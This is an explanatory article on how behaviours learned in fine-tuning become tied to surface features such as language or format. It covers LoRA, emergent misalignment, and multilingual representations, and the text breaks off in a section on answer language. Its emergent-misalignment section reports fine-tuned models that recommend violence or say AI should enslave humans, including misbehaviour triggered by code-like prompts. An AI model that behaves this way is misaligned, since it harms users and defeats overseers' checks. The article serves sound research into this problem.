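# How surface features such as language become tied to behaviours learned in fine-tuning

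## Fine-tuning, traits and surface features

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to make a general model perform a task, adopt a manner or follow a set of rules. The datasets tend to be more uniform than the model's later uses. Every training example may be in the same language, for instance, or begin with the same instruction.

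Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on several thousand questions about health and money, each with a harmful answer, all in Spanish. The model now gives bad advice in Spanish. Someone then asks it in English how to treat a burn. The answer may be just as bad if the model learned a general habit of giving bad advice, or as good as it was before fine-tuning if the habit covers only Spanish. The model may also give bad answers in English, but less often than in Spanish. The training data fit all three outcomes equally well.

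### What fine-tuning changes

A language model computes, from the text so far, a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The computation depends on the model's weights, of which large models have billions, and fine-tuning adjusts those weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as follows, for a dataset $\mathcal{Z}$ of prompts $x$ with target answers $y$, and weights $\Phi$:

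$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{Z}} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model gives each token $y_t$ of each answer a probability based on the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Fine-tuning raises the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The training loss is this sum with its sign reversed, so a lower loss means a closer fit to the answers in the dataset.

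Adjusting every weight is expensive. GPT-3, the largest model in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, has 175 billion of them. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. Where a layer of the original model multiplies its input $v$ by a matrix $W_0$, the adapted layer computes

$$h = W_0 v + BAv$$

Here $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, where the rank $r$ can be very small. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. GPT-3's internal vectors have 12,288 entries, so a square matrix of that width holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-one pair of $A$ and $B$ holds fewer than 25,000. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model.

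The few thousand weights of a rank-one adapter can hold either a general behaviour or a local one, and this case is simple enough to show how each could arise. $A$ is a single row, so $Av$ is one number, which the layer computes from its input. $B$ is one fixed vector, and the adapter adds $B$, scaled by that number, to the layer's output. If $Av$ is large whenever the prompt asks for advice, and adding $B$ makes advice worse, then advice gets worse in every language. If $Av$ is large mainly for requests in Spanish, advice gets worse mainly in Spanish.

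### Why the loss leaves the scope open

The objective sums only over the training pairs. If these are all in Spanish, a model that gives bad advice in every language and one that gives it only in Spanish have the same loss, provided they assign the same probabilities to the training answers. Their different behaviour on English prompts does not affect the loss. Which of the two models training produces therefore depends on factors outside the dataset, such as how the original model represents Spanish and English, and which change to the weights the training procedure reaches first.

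*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls this underspecification, because the data show that a behaviour should occur but seldom show where it should stop.

The developer can break the tie by adding English questions with good answers. The model that gives bad advice everywhere fits these badly, so its loss rises and training favours the version that gives bad advice only in Spanish. Examples like these, in which both the feature and the behaviour are absent, are called contrast data. Adding English questions with bad answers would instead favour the model that gives bad advice everywhere.

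A developer can also add examples that have the feature but lack the behaviour. Murray and colleagues tried this with Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its training data. About 250 of its training questions had the form "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with an answer that corrected the false premise. The finished model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The wording of the question had become enough to trigger a denial, even when the premise was true. Models trained with added questions of the same form, but with true premises and proper answers, made these mistaken denials less often.

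### Surface features and bound traits

A surface feature is a property of a text's form rather than its content. Examples include language, dialect, format, length and a fixed opening phrase. Some are so minor that nobody building the dataset would think to look for them. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, with 85% of those in a single dataset of coding problems. Murray and colleagues found that the model sometimes answers formally worded requests with code that nobody asked for.

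A trait is a behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests or writing in capitals, whose rate an experimenter can measure over many responses. A model can therefore have more or less of a trait.

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke call a trait conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the trait is substantially stronger when the pattern is present than across a diverse set of prompts that lack it. A shorter name for this is a "bound trait". The set must be diverse because a single English prompt might draw a good answer for reasons unrelated to English. Riché and Warncke also describe a result that is easy to misread. An experimenter trains a model with one system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), tests it with another, and sees almost no change. The training may have failed, or it may have worked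 but bound the trait to the original system prompt. The experimenter can tell which only by testing the model with the original prompt restored.

Suppose the original model gives harmful advice in neither language, and the Spanish-trained model gives it in 40% of its Spanish answers. If it also gives harmful advice in about 40% of its answers to varied English prompts, the trait has transferred fully. A rate of 15% would be partial transfer, and a rate of zero would mean the trait is confined to its cue. Partial transfer and confinement can both count as binding, because the definition requires a substantial gap but doesn't specify its size.

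### Three roles for language

So far "in Spanish" has covered several things. The language of the prompt is a cue the model has before it starts writing. The language of the answer becomes a cue as the model writes, because the objective conditions every token on the answer so far ($y_{<t}$). After one Spanish sentence, the model is continuing a Spanish text, whatever the language of the question. The language of the answer can also be the trait that the training teaches.

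That last case appears in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). The researchers took 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives risky financial, medical or sporting advice, and translated the assistant's answers into German but left the users' questions unchanged. Fine-tuning on this set teaches the model to give harmful advice and also to tend to reply in German, which the researchers measured with language-detection software. German is a learned behaviour here and cannot serve as a cue in the question, because the questions are not in German.

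In most multilingual datasets, each prompt and its answer are in the same language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to generate 1,000 harmless prompt-and-answer pairs in English and translate both parts into eight other languages, so every Portuguese prompt, for example, has a Portuguese answer. This is the natural way to build such a dataset, but it means the loss cannot separate the language of the prompt from the language of the answer. Testing the model in English then changes both at once, so a trait that disappears could have depended on either. Separating them requires tests in which the prompt asks for an answer in another language. For the model trained on Spanish advice, the combinations would be as follows.

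| Prompt | Answer | What frequent bad advice would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spanish | The model learned what the training data taught |
| Spanish | English | A Spanish prompt is enough |
| English | Spanish | A Spanish answer is enough |
| English | English | The trait needs neither |

Models do not always answer in the language the user expects, a fault known as language confusion, and this complicates such tests. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on English alone made the fault worse for users who wrote in another language and expected a reply in it. It also reports that a training mixture with only 10% multilingual data almost eliminated replies with whole lines in the wrong language. An experimenter therefore has to check the language of the answers as well as set the language of the prompts. *Mechanistic Understanding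 and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025), for example, measures the share of responses in which every line is in the correct language.

Hawkins and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmful requests both before and after fine-tuning. The initial rates were usually lower in other languages than in English, so comparing only the final rates would mix the effect of fine-tuning with an existing difference.

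### Emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence on bound traits comes from work on emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, such as recommending violence or asserting that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

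Training on bad advice also causes emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it after training on incorrect answers about subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, at higher rates than after training on insecure code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in models with as few as half a billion weights, and from a single rank-one LoRA adapter. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reserves the term for an increase in misaligned behaviour where both the prompt and the content of the answer lie outside the training domain, which excludes a model that only continues to write insecure code.

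Even a behaviour that spreads this far from its source is often partly bound to surface features. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers from the insecure-code model when they asked it to answer the same questions in JSON, a data format, or as a Python string. Both formats resemble the code in the training set. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) then mixed insecure code with harmless chat in the training data. A version of GPT-4o trained on 90% code and 10% chat gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions, but to 25% when the system prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template. The chat examples had served as contrast data, and the misalignment was almost entirely confined to prompts that resembled the code.

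Response length can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. The researchers traced most of this effect to a difference in response length between the datasets. After they evened out the lengths while preserving the meaning, they could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back.

### Directions in the internal state

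Researchers can also look for a trait inside the model. While a model processes text, each layer produces long vectors of numbers, its activations, which make up the model's internal state. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property varies. To find one for misalignment, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice and takes the average activations at a single layer, once over misaligned responses and once over aligned ones. The direction is the difference:

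$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{misaligned}} - \bar{h}_{\text{aligned}}$$

A difference between averages might accompany the behaviour without causing it, so the researchers also changed the activations directly. Adding $d$ to the activations of an ordinary chat model made it misaligned. Removing the component along $d$ from the fine-tuned model's activations made it aligned again. According to *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, removing a direction taken from one fine-tuned model also reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on other datasets.

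That result is limited by a surface feature, the format of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions from advice and general chat data were very similar, but those from data in code format had low similarity to them, sometimes below zero. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice increased its misalignment.

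Whether one direction can work across several languages depends on how much of the model's internal state stays the same when a sentence is translated. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* tested a case similar to the Spanish advice example, but with English as the training language. It fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a family of small multilingual models, and tested the result in eight languages, including Portuguese and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight and transferred most strongly to those whose internal representations overlapped most with a shared misalignment direction. So far, the evidence for this pattern comes from only one model family, with 3.35 billion weights.

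## How multilingual models represent language and meaning

A translation keeps the meaning of a sentence but changes almost every word. A multilingual model needs to represent both the meaning, to give a sensible answer, and the language, to answer in the right one. In the simplest account, the model's internal state is the sum of a language-specific component, which is much the same for every sentence in a language, and a language-neutral component, which is much the same for every translation of a sentence.

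### Separating the two components

To estimate the language-specific component, researchers run many sentences in one language through a model and record one vector per sentence at a chosen layer, usually the average over the sentence's tokens. The average of those vectors is the language mean, or centroid:

$$\mu_L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad h_i = \mu_L + r_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the state for sentence $i$ in language $L$, and $r_i$ is the remainder after subtracting the mean, a step called centring. Any set of vectors can be split this way, so the split alone proves nothing. The test is whether a sentence and its translation have similar remainders.

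In the made-up example below, each state has only two numbers and the remainders match exactly.

| Sentence | English state | Spanish state | Remainder in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bread is fresh | (7, 4) | (1, 4) | (−2, 1) |
| The train is late | (9, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, −2) |
| The lake is deep | (11, 4) | (5, 4) | (2, 1) |
| Language mean | (9, 3) | (3, 3) | |

Before centring, the English sentence about bread is 6 units from its Spanish translation and only 2 from the Spanish sentence about the lake, so a search for the nearest Spanish sentence returns the one about the lake. After centring, every sentence is at the same point as its translation.

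Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, ran this search on 3,000 sentences in six languages. They used multilingual BERT, an early Google model that learned to fill in missing words in Wikipedia text from 104 languages. The nearest vector belonged to the right translation 77.6% of the time before centring and 83.8% after. For XLM-R, a similar model trained on more text, the rate rose from 88.3% to 92.3%. Fitting a linear map on at most 3,000 sentence pairs per language pair raised multilingual BERT's rate to 98.3%, so translations correspond more closely than a fixed shift can capture.

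They also trained a simple classifier to identify which of 73 languages a sentence was in from its vector alone. Centring lowered its accuracy from 96.0% to 85.3%, so the mean holds some of the information about language, but much of it remains after centring. The exact share is uncertain because an earlier version of the work, *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2019), reported a much larger fall, from 91.9% to 28.5%.

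If language is largely an offset, changing the offset should change the language. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT*, tried this by feeding in English sentences and adding a multiple of the difference between two language means to every token's state at one layer:

$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{English}})$$

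The remaining layers then predicted Chinese or French words, mostly word-by-word translations of the English. A larger $\alpha$ converted more of the English words. The translations were poor, and some outputs mixed Chinese characters with untranslated stretches of English. Still, one vector, used for every sentence, changed the language and kept much of the meaning.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, extended the analysis to 88 languages in XLM-R. They described each language by its mean and by the directions in which its token states vary most, typically about 335 out of 768. They then projected the states of one language onto the directions of another and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Predictions got far worse when they also moved the states to the other language's mean, but when they kept the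 original mean, the damage in the middle layers was moderate. The token states of different languages in XLM-R thus vary in similar directions around different means. In layer eight, the Spanish and Chinese directions differed by about as much as a two-degree rotation would produce.

Shifting states by the difference of means, as Liu and colleagues had done, substantially raised the share of predicted words in the target language. When Chang and colleagues combined the shift with a projection onto the target language's own directions, that share rose from 10% to 47%, and the share in the original language fell from 75% to 21%. They also found directions that carried the same information in every language, such as whether a word was a noun or a verb. Because 52 of the 88 languages in their sample were Indo-European, it may overstate how alike languages are in general.

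### Early, middle and late layers

Multilingual BERT and XLM-R fill in missing tokens, whereas the models that developers now fine-tune generate text one token at a time. According to most accounts, the early layers of these generative models convert the words of a particular language into a form shared across languages, the middle layers operate on that form, and the late layers convert the result into words of the output language.

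Some of the evidence comes from individual neurons. A neuron here is a single number that a layer computes from its input, and the layer adds a fixed vector to the state, scaled by that number. Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for language-specific neurons by measuring how often each neuron is active in each language. They scored each neuron by how evenly its activity is spread across languages, so one active almost only in Japanese scores low. The low-scoring neurons cluster in the first and last layers, according to *Beyond Language* (2026).

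In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) propose that many of these neurons move states between a language's own region and a shared one. They ran parallel questions in five languages through Meta's Llama 3 8B and plotted the states at each layer. States for different languages began apart, drew together in the middle layers and separated again near the end. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never fully joined the others.

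They then picked out the 1,000 neurons that did most to move states towards the shared region, about 0.2% of the total, and switched them off. On questions that the model had previously answered reasonably well, its score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell by 0.49 in Italian and 0.41 in Dutch, while switching off 1,000 random neurons lowered it by at most 0.04. The score fell by 0.15 in Japanese and only 0.06 in Korean. The Korean result fits the hypothesis poorly, since Korean states start far from the shared region and would seem to need to move the most.

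Activation patching gives more direct evidence about the order in which a model determines the output language and the meaning. Researchers copy the state from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024). One prompt called for translating the German word for "book" into Italian, and another for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. Copying at layers up to 11 made little difference, and the most likely answer was still the Chinese word for "lemon". From layer 12 to about 16, the most likely answer was *limone*, the Italian word for "lemon". After that it was *libro*, the Italian word for "book". This means that between layers 12 and 16 the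 copied state already carried the output language but not yet the word to translate.

Dumas and colleagues also tested whether the model represents a concept separately for each language. They averaged the states for one word across several languages and inserted the average in place of the word's own state. Translation improved. If the representations were separate, the average should have been a useless blend. The result held in six other models.

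Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, added a control that separates language from content. They found texts that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied internal states from the good run into the bad one. As the control, they copied states from a good run on an unrelated text. In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, copying at layer 16 switched the output to English equally well whichever text the state came from. At layer 17, the content began to matter. On a four-option reading test, copying states from the matching question at that layer brought accuracy to 71%, compared with 26%, about chance, for states from the wrong question.

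Switches to languages other than English mostly came later, around layers 22 to 24, and often failed. Switching from Khmer to Chinese worked for 44% of outputs, but switching from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish worked for only 12%. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order, with an English default first, then content, then the final language.

This seems to contradict Dumas and colleagues' finding that the output language came before the concept, but the choice of languages may explain the difference. In Qian and Scherrer's tests, English and other languages with plentiful training text and Latin script switched early, and Italian has both of these traits.

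Circuit tracing, which maps how internal features activate one another as a model produces an output, provides similar evidence. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic that found circuits serving several languages, often with English as the default internal representation.

### Working in English, or in concepts near English

The English default has encouraged a popular claim that models think in English and translate at the end. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) examined this claim in Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English. They used the logit lens, which takes a state from a middle layer and turns it into word probabilities using the model's own final step. When the task was to translate the French *fleur* into Chinese, the middle layers gave "flower", and the Chinese word replaced it only in the last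 few layers.

One explanation is that the model translates *fleur* into the English word, works with that word, and translates again. Wendler and colleagues prefer another, in which the middle layers hold a concept that belongs to no language but is closer to English words than to Chinese ones. The two explanations differ on whether the middle layers could preserve a distinction that English lacks, such as the one Spanish makes between an informal "you" (*tú*) and a formal one (*usted*). A model that translated both into the English word would lose the distinction, whereas a concept near "you" could preserve it.

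The logit lens cannot easily separate these explanations, because it has to express every state as a word. It scores each word by how well the state lines up with that word's output vector, then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a concept scores 3 for "flower" and 2 for its Chinese equivalent, and no other word is in the running. The probabilities are

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+e^2} \approx 0.73 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^2}{e^3+e^2} \approx 0.27$$

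A slight bias towards English appears as a clear preference for the English word. Dumas and colleagues' averaging experiment favours the concept explanation, because the model could translate from a blend of several languages, which is not an English word.

How strongly a model appears to lean towards English also depends on how the lean is measured. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared the logit lens with a statistical method that assigns a state to the language whose typical states it most resembles. The logit lens gave English much more weight, while the statistical method more often favoured the languages of the task. The two methods seldom agreed on the dominant language, even at the end of a model's training. Some of the lean nonetheless comes from the model itself. In translation tasks that did not involve English, the English word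 was a strong competitor in Llama 2, weaker in Aya-23 and weakest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three.

The amount of training text in each language also seems to matter. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) compared states across languages in a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. The states for high-resource languages, which have a lot of training text, were consistently more similar to the states for English.

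### Language identity in the middle layers

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, found that a sentence's language can still be identified from its state in the middle of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, so the middle of this model is not strictly language-neutral. They took 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and computed a centroid, or average state, for each language. At layers 1, 8 and 16, about 98 to 99% of sentences were nearest to their own language's centroid. The groups overlapped a little more at layer 8 than at layer 16 but remained distinct. Results were similar for a second set of sentences, from TED talks.

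Martins and Dunn then trained a classifier for each layer on about 200 languages, with 5,000 sentences from each. The average F1 score, which is 1 when there are no misses and no false alarms, was 0.91 at the first layer and never dropped below 0.88. Writing systems explain part of this. Thai, the only language in the set that uses the Thai script, scored almost 1, while Hindi, which shares its script with several others, scored about 0.75. But writing systems can't be the whole explanation, because Spanish and Portuguese, which share an alphabet and most of their vocabulary, scored 0.97 and 0.94 at layer 8.

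The strict version of the layer account is therefore wrong, at least for this model. The results do not contradict the weaker version, in which the middle layers also hold a component that translations share. In the table of made-up sentences above, every English state is closer to the English mean than to the Spanish one, yet translations match exactly once each language's mean is subtracted. Martins and Dunn compared translations without subtracting the language means, so their test could not have detected such a match. They accept that their results don't rule out shared concepts.

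The plots in which languages merge can also be reconciled with this result. Tezuka and Inoue plotted only the two directions along which the states varied most, and languages that overlap in those two can be well separated in a third. They also took the state at a sentence's last token, while Martins and Dunn averaged over all its tokens, including the small grammatical words that help identify a language. Chang and colleagues had already found that the directions separating languages in XLM-R hardly change through the middle layers. Language identity therefore seems to be present at every depth, alongside a shared component that is clearest in the middle.

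### Information that is present but unused

A classifier can find information that the model itself ignores. Suppose a state has two numbers, $h_1$ for meaning and $h_2$ for language, and the next layer computes

$$1 \cdot h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2$$

An experimenter can read the language from $h_2$ without error, yet changing $h_2$ does not affect anything the model does later. To show that a model uses the information, the experimenter has to alter it and check the output. Martins and Dunn call the separation at layer 8 initial evidence that the model uses language-specific information there, but they did not test this by altering a state and checking the output.

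Qian and Scherrer found that a signal for the target language can be readable in a model's internal state without controlling the output language. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a state as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. At layers 24 and 25 of Gemma, 50 of these features captured 91 to 95% of the direction that separates closely related target languages, such as Swedish and Nynorsk. But adding and removing the relevant features at the last token did not change the output language, and replacing the whole state switched only 6 to 7% of outputs. When the target was English, the same replacement at the same layer switched at least 76%. The model may choose between related languages at other tokens, which Qian and Scherrer did not edit, so the result shows only that the readable signal at the last token does not control the output.

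The opposite also happened. The switch to English at layer 16 was powerful, but no small set of features could reproduce it.

For fine-tuning, even unused information matters, because training can put it to use. The rank-one adapter described earlier computes a single number, $Av$, from its input $v$. If that input splits into a language mean and a remainder, so does the number:

$$Av = A\mu_L + Ar$$

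The first term depends only on the language, and the second depends on the remainder, which includes the meaning of the request. Training can make either term large, so the adapter can end up working mainly in one language or in every language whose remainders are similar. A shared component therefore makes transfer between languages possible but does not guarantee it.

### Shared structure without joint training

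Joint training is the usual explanation for the shared component. One set of weights has to serve every language, so languages come to reuse the same machinery. Words that several languages share could also act as anchors, but Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Karthikeyan K and colleagues that suggests anchors aren't necessary. A BERT model could transfer what it had learned from English to an altered English with none of the same vocabulary, but not when the researchers scrambled the word order, so similar structure seemed to matter more than shared words.

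Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, removed joint training altogether. They took models that other groups had each trained on a single language, with separate weights and vocabularies and no matching texts. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the non-English training data of the nine main models. The researchers ran parallel sentences through pairs of models and looked for one rotation (or reflection) $W$ that would carry the first model's states $X$ onto the second's, $Y$:

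$$W^\star = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \lVert XW - Y \rVert^2$$

The condition $W^\top W = I$ means that $W$ can rotate or reflect the whole set of states but cannot stretch or bend it, so no such $W$ would fit well if the two sets had different shapes. $W$ was fitted on about 4,000 sentence pairs and tested on the rest. Applying $W$ raised the share of sentences whose nearest state in the second model belonged to the right translation from 0.2% to 88.7%. More flexible maps fitted the individual numbers more closely but matched fewer sentences to the right translation.

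Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the other model could use a rotated state. They ran an English model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is", rotated its states for the country, and inserted them into a German model that was completing the same kind of sentence about a different country. In 85% of cases, the capital from the English prompt became more likely in the German model. They call this flipping the prediction, but the measure counts any increase in probability, even one too small to change the answer. States from the German model itself succeeded 98% of the time, and random vectors with matching statistics succeeded about half the time. Across five target languages, the rotated states succeeded in 66 to 85% of cases.

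The models matched more closely when they had more training data and when the two languages had similar syntax. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the shared structure comes from language itself and the world it describes. For example, French and German texts both say that Paris is in France, so a model that predicts either well has to represent that relation somehow. Their evidence is strongest for small models and widely used languages, because the main models had 125 million weights and the patching tests covered only six languages.

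Joint training still gives languages a common set of coordinates, which separate training does not. A vector from the English model was of no use in the German model until the researchers had fitted a rotation between the two models' coordinates. A multilingual model processes all its languages with the same weights, so any change to those weights from fine-tuning on Spanish text is also present when the model processes English.

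## Why a shared representation is not enough for transfer

Even when two languages share much of a model's internal state, fine-tuning may change only how the model turns that state into words in the training language. The effect of sharing is hard to isolate in ordinary multilingual models because researchers don't control how much the languages overlap, as they can with invented languages.

### A board game in several languages

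Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, trained small models to predict legal next moves in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white pieces on a board of 64 squares. They wrote each game as a sequence of moves in invented languages, each with its own tokens for the moves. The languages all describe the same thing, the position on the board, which the researchers always know.

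An atomic language uses one token per move, a split language uses one to three, and a compositional language represents the row and column separately. The models had eight layers, and those in the main alignment tests were trained on 20 million games, each written in a randomly chosen language.

To measure alignment, Hua and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the board position from the model's sixth-layer state during games in one language. They then applied the probe unchanged to games in another language. In a model whose two languages had no tokens in common, one probe identified 96.5% of squares correctly in its own language but only 52.7% in the other. The board representations for the two languages may still have had similar structure in different coordinates, like those in Zhou and colleagues' separately trained models, but a probe fitted to one language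 could not detect that.

Alignment improved when the languages shared a few anchor tokens, which stood for the same move in both. With one anchor, the probe's accuracy across two atomic languages rose from 53% to 82%, and with two it reached 97%. When an atomic language was paired with a split or compositional one, it took four anchors to reach the same level.

The aligned models also used the shared board position to predict moves. Hua and colleagues edited the internal state so that it encoded a different board, then checked whether the predicted moves suited the new board. The average error was 0.19 when they edited with a probe from the same language and 0.20 with a probe from the other language, compared with 2.68 without an edit.

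To measure transfer separately from alignment, they first trained models on games that all opened with the same three moves, which left the models weak at other games. They then fine-tuned on varied games in one language and recorded how often the model's top prediction was a legal move in each language. With eight anchors, alignment was high for every type of language pair, but predictions in the second language got worse as fine-tuning went on. The models without anchors showed no transfer either.

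Transfer appeared when Hua and colleagues changed the output so that a model reading games in either of two languages always predicted the next move in a third vocabulary, common to both. When both languages were atomic, fine-tuning on one improved predictions for both equally. Transfer was slightly weaker for split and compositional languages. The pattern was the same in models with four languages.

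Transfer may fail because of the output vectors, which the model compares with its final state to score each token. When each language has its own tokens, fine-tuning can improve the scores by adjusting the training language's output vectors. This doesn't help the other language, even if the final state is identical in both. When the languages share a vocabulary, any such adjustment helps both. Separate output vectors would explain why the second language failed to improve, but not why it got worse. For it to get worse, fine-tuning must also have disturbed something the second language depended on.

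One counterexample shows that alignment does not guarantee transfer, but not how often transfer fails in practice. The invented languages had fewer than 180 tokens each, and natural languages have no common vocabulary in which a model could write every answer.

### Making real languages more alike

Better alignment between natural languages usually goes with better transfer. In *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*, Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned four models on English tasks and tested them in five other languages. They counted a word as aligned if its translation was closer to it than any other word in either language. The rank correlation between alignment and transfer was between 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

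A correlation like this can have a common cause, since a language with plenty of training text may do well on both measures. A more direct test is realignment, in which researchers train the model to bring its representations of translations closer together, then check whether fine-tuning transfers better. Gaschi and colleagues found that it sometimes did. In distilmBERT, a small model, realignment raised accuracy at labelling parts of speech in Arabic from 51.0% to 66.8% after fine-tuning in English. That was better than XLM-R Large, a model about five times the size. But realignment did not significantly improve accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

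Fine-tuning can also undo alignment. It reduced the alignment score by as much as 96% in the part-of-speech task, which was also the task where realignment helped most. Realignment may therefore work partly by protecting alignment during fine-tuning, which would explain why it adds little where fine-tuning leaves alignment intact.

*Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Liu and Niehues, 2025) tested realignment in larger generative models. The task was to pick out details such as times and places from short requests. Fine-tuning used five languages and alternated between steps on the task and steps that pulled the representations of translations together in the middle layer. The models were then tested on 15 other languages. In Llama 3 8B, the share of sentences whose nearest match was their translation rose from 39.4% to 73.2%, but the task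 score in the 15 languages rose only from 60.2 to 61.7 out of 100. In Qwen2.5 7B, the task score rose from 53.5 to 55.3 although the translation measure did not improve, so this measure of alignment did not capture whatever raised the score.

### Do the two objectives conflict?

Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, proposed that alignment and the later task push the model's weights in opposing directions. They realigned XLM-R with up to 100,000 translated sentence pairs for each of four language pairs, three of which included Kazakh. For each language pair, they trained with seven combinations of up to three objectives: bringing translated sentences together, bringing words from translated sentences together, and filling in missing words. They then fine-tuned each of the 28 resulting models in English, either to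 label parts of speech or to classify sentences by topic, and tested it in nine other languages.

| Task | Weights trained on the task | Accuracy without realignment | Change with realignment, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | All | 72% | −3 to +4 |
| Parts of speech | Final classifier only | 63% | −9 to +10 |
| Sentence topics | All | 88% | −4 to +1 |
| Sentence topics | Final classifier only | 72% | −20 to +15 |

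Realignment made little difference when task training could change the whole model, but it mattered more when the researchers froze the model and trained only a final classifier. In that setting, every combination that included the sentence objective improved topic classification by 10 to 15 points. The best of these results was still no better than the result of fine-tuning the whole original model.

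To test their hypothesis, Veitsman and colleagues compared gradients. The gradient $g$ of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. A small alignment step of size $\eta$ changes the task loss approximately as follows:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{align}}) \approx L_{\text{task}}(\theta) - \eta\; g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{align}}$$

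Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. The alignment step also improves task performance if the two gradients point the same way, worsens it if they point in opposite directions, and makes almost no difference if they are perpendicular.

Most of the gradients were close to perpendicular. For parts of speech, the cosine similarity was between −0.10 and 0.10 in 27 of the 28 models and −0.78 in the other. For sentence topics, it ranged from −0.05 to 0.18 and was highest on average after training with the sentence objective alone. "Opposing directions" therefore overstates the conflict, since alignment training mostly changed the model in ways that neither helped nor hurt the task.

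Another, simpler explanation for some of the null results is that the realignment was weak. XLM-R already gave Spanish and English translations a cosine similarity of about 0.98, and most improvements across language pairs were below 0.02. The word objective on its own made alignment worse. For Kazakh and English, the share of sentences whose translation was among the five nearest fell by 67 percentage points, so the poor task results that followed don't show that better alignment fails to help.

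### The language of the answer

In the Othello models, transfer depended on the output vocabulary. Natural languages have a similar problem called language confusion, in which a model may apply a skill learned in English to a French question but answer in English.

Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *CoCo-CoLa*, measured the skill and the answer language separately. They fine-tuned four models on quiz questions that existed in seven languages. For each test language $L$, they used questions whose correct answer differs between $L$ and English, and calculated

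$$\text{ratio}(L) = \frac{\text{correct answers in } L}{\text{correct answers in } L + \text{correct answers in English}}$$

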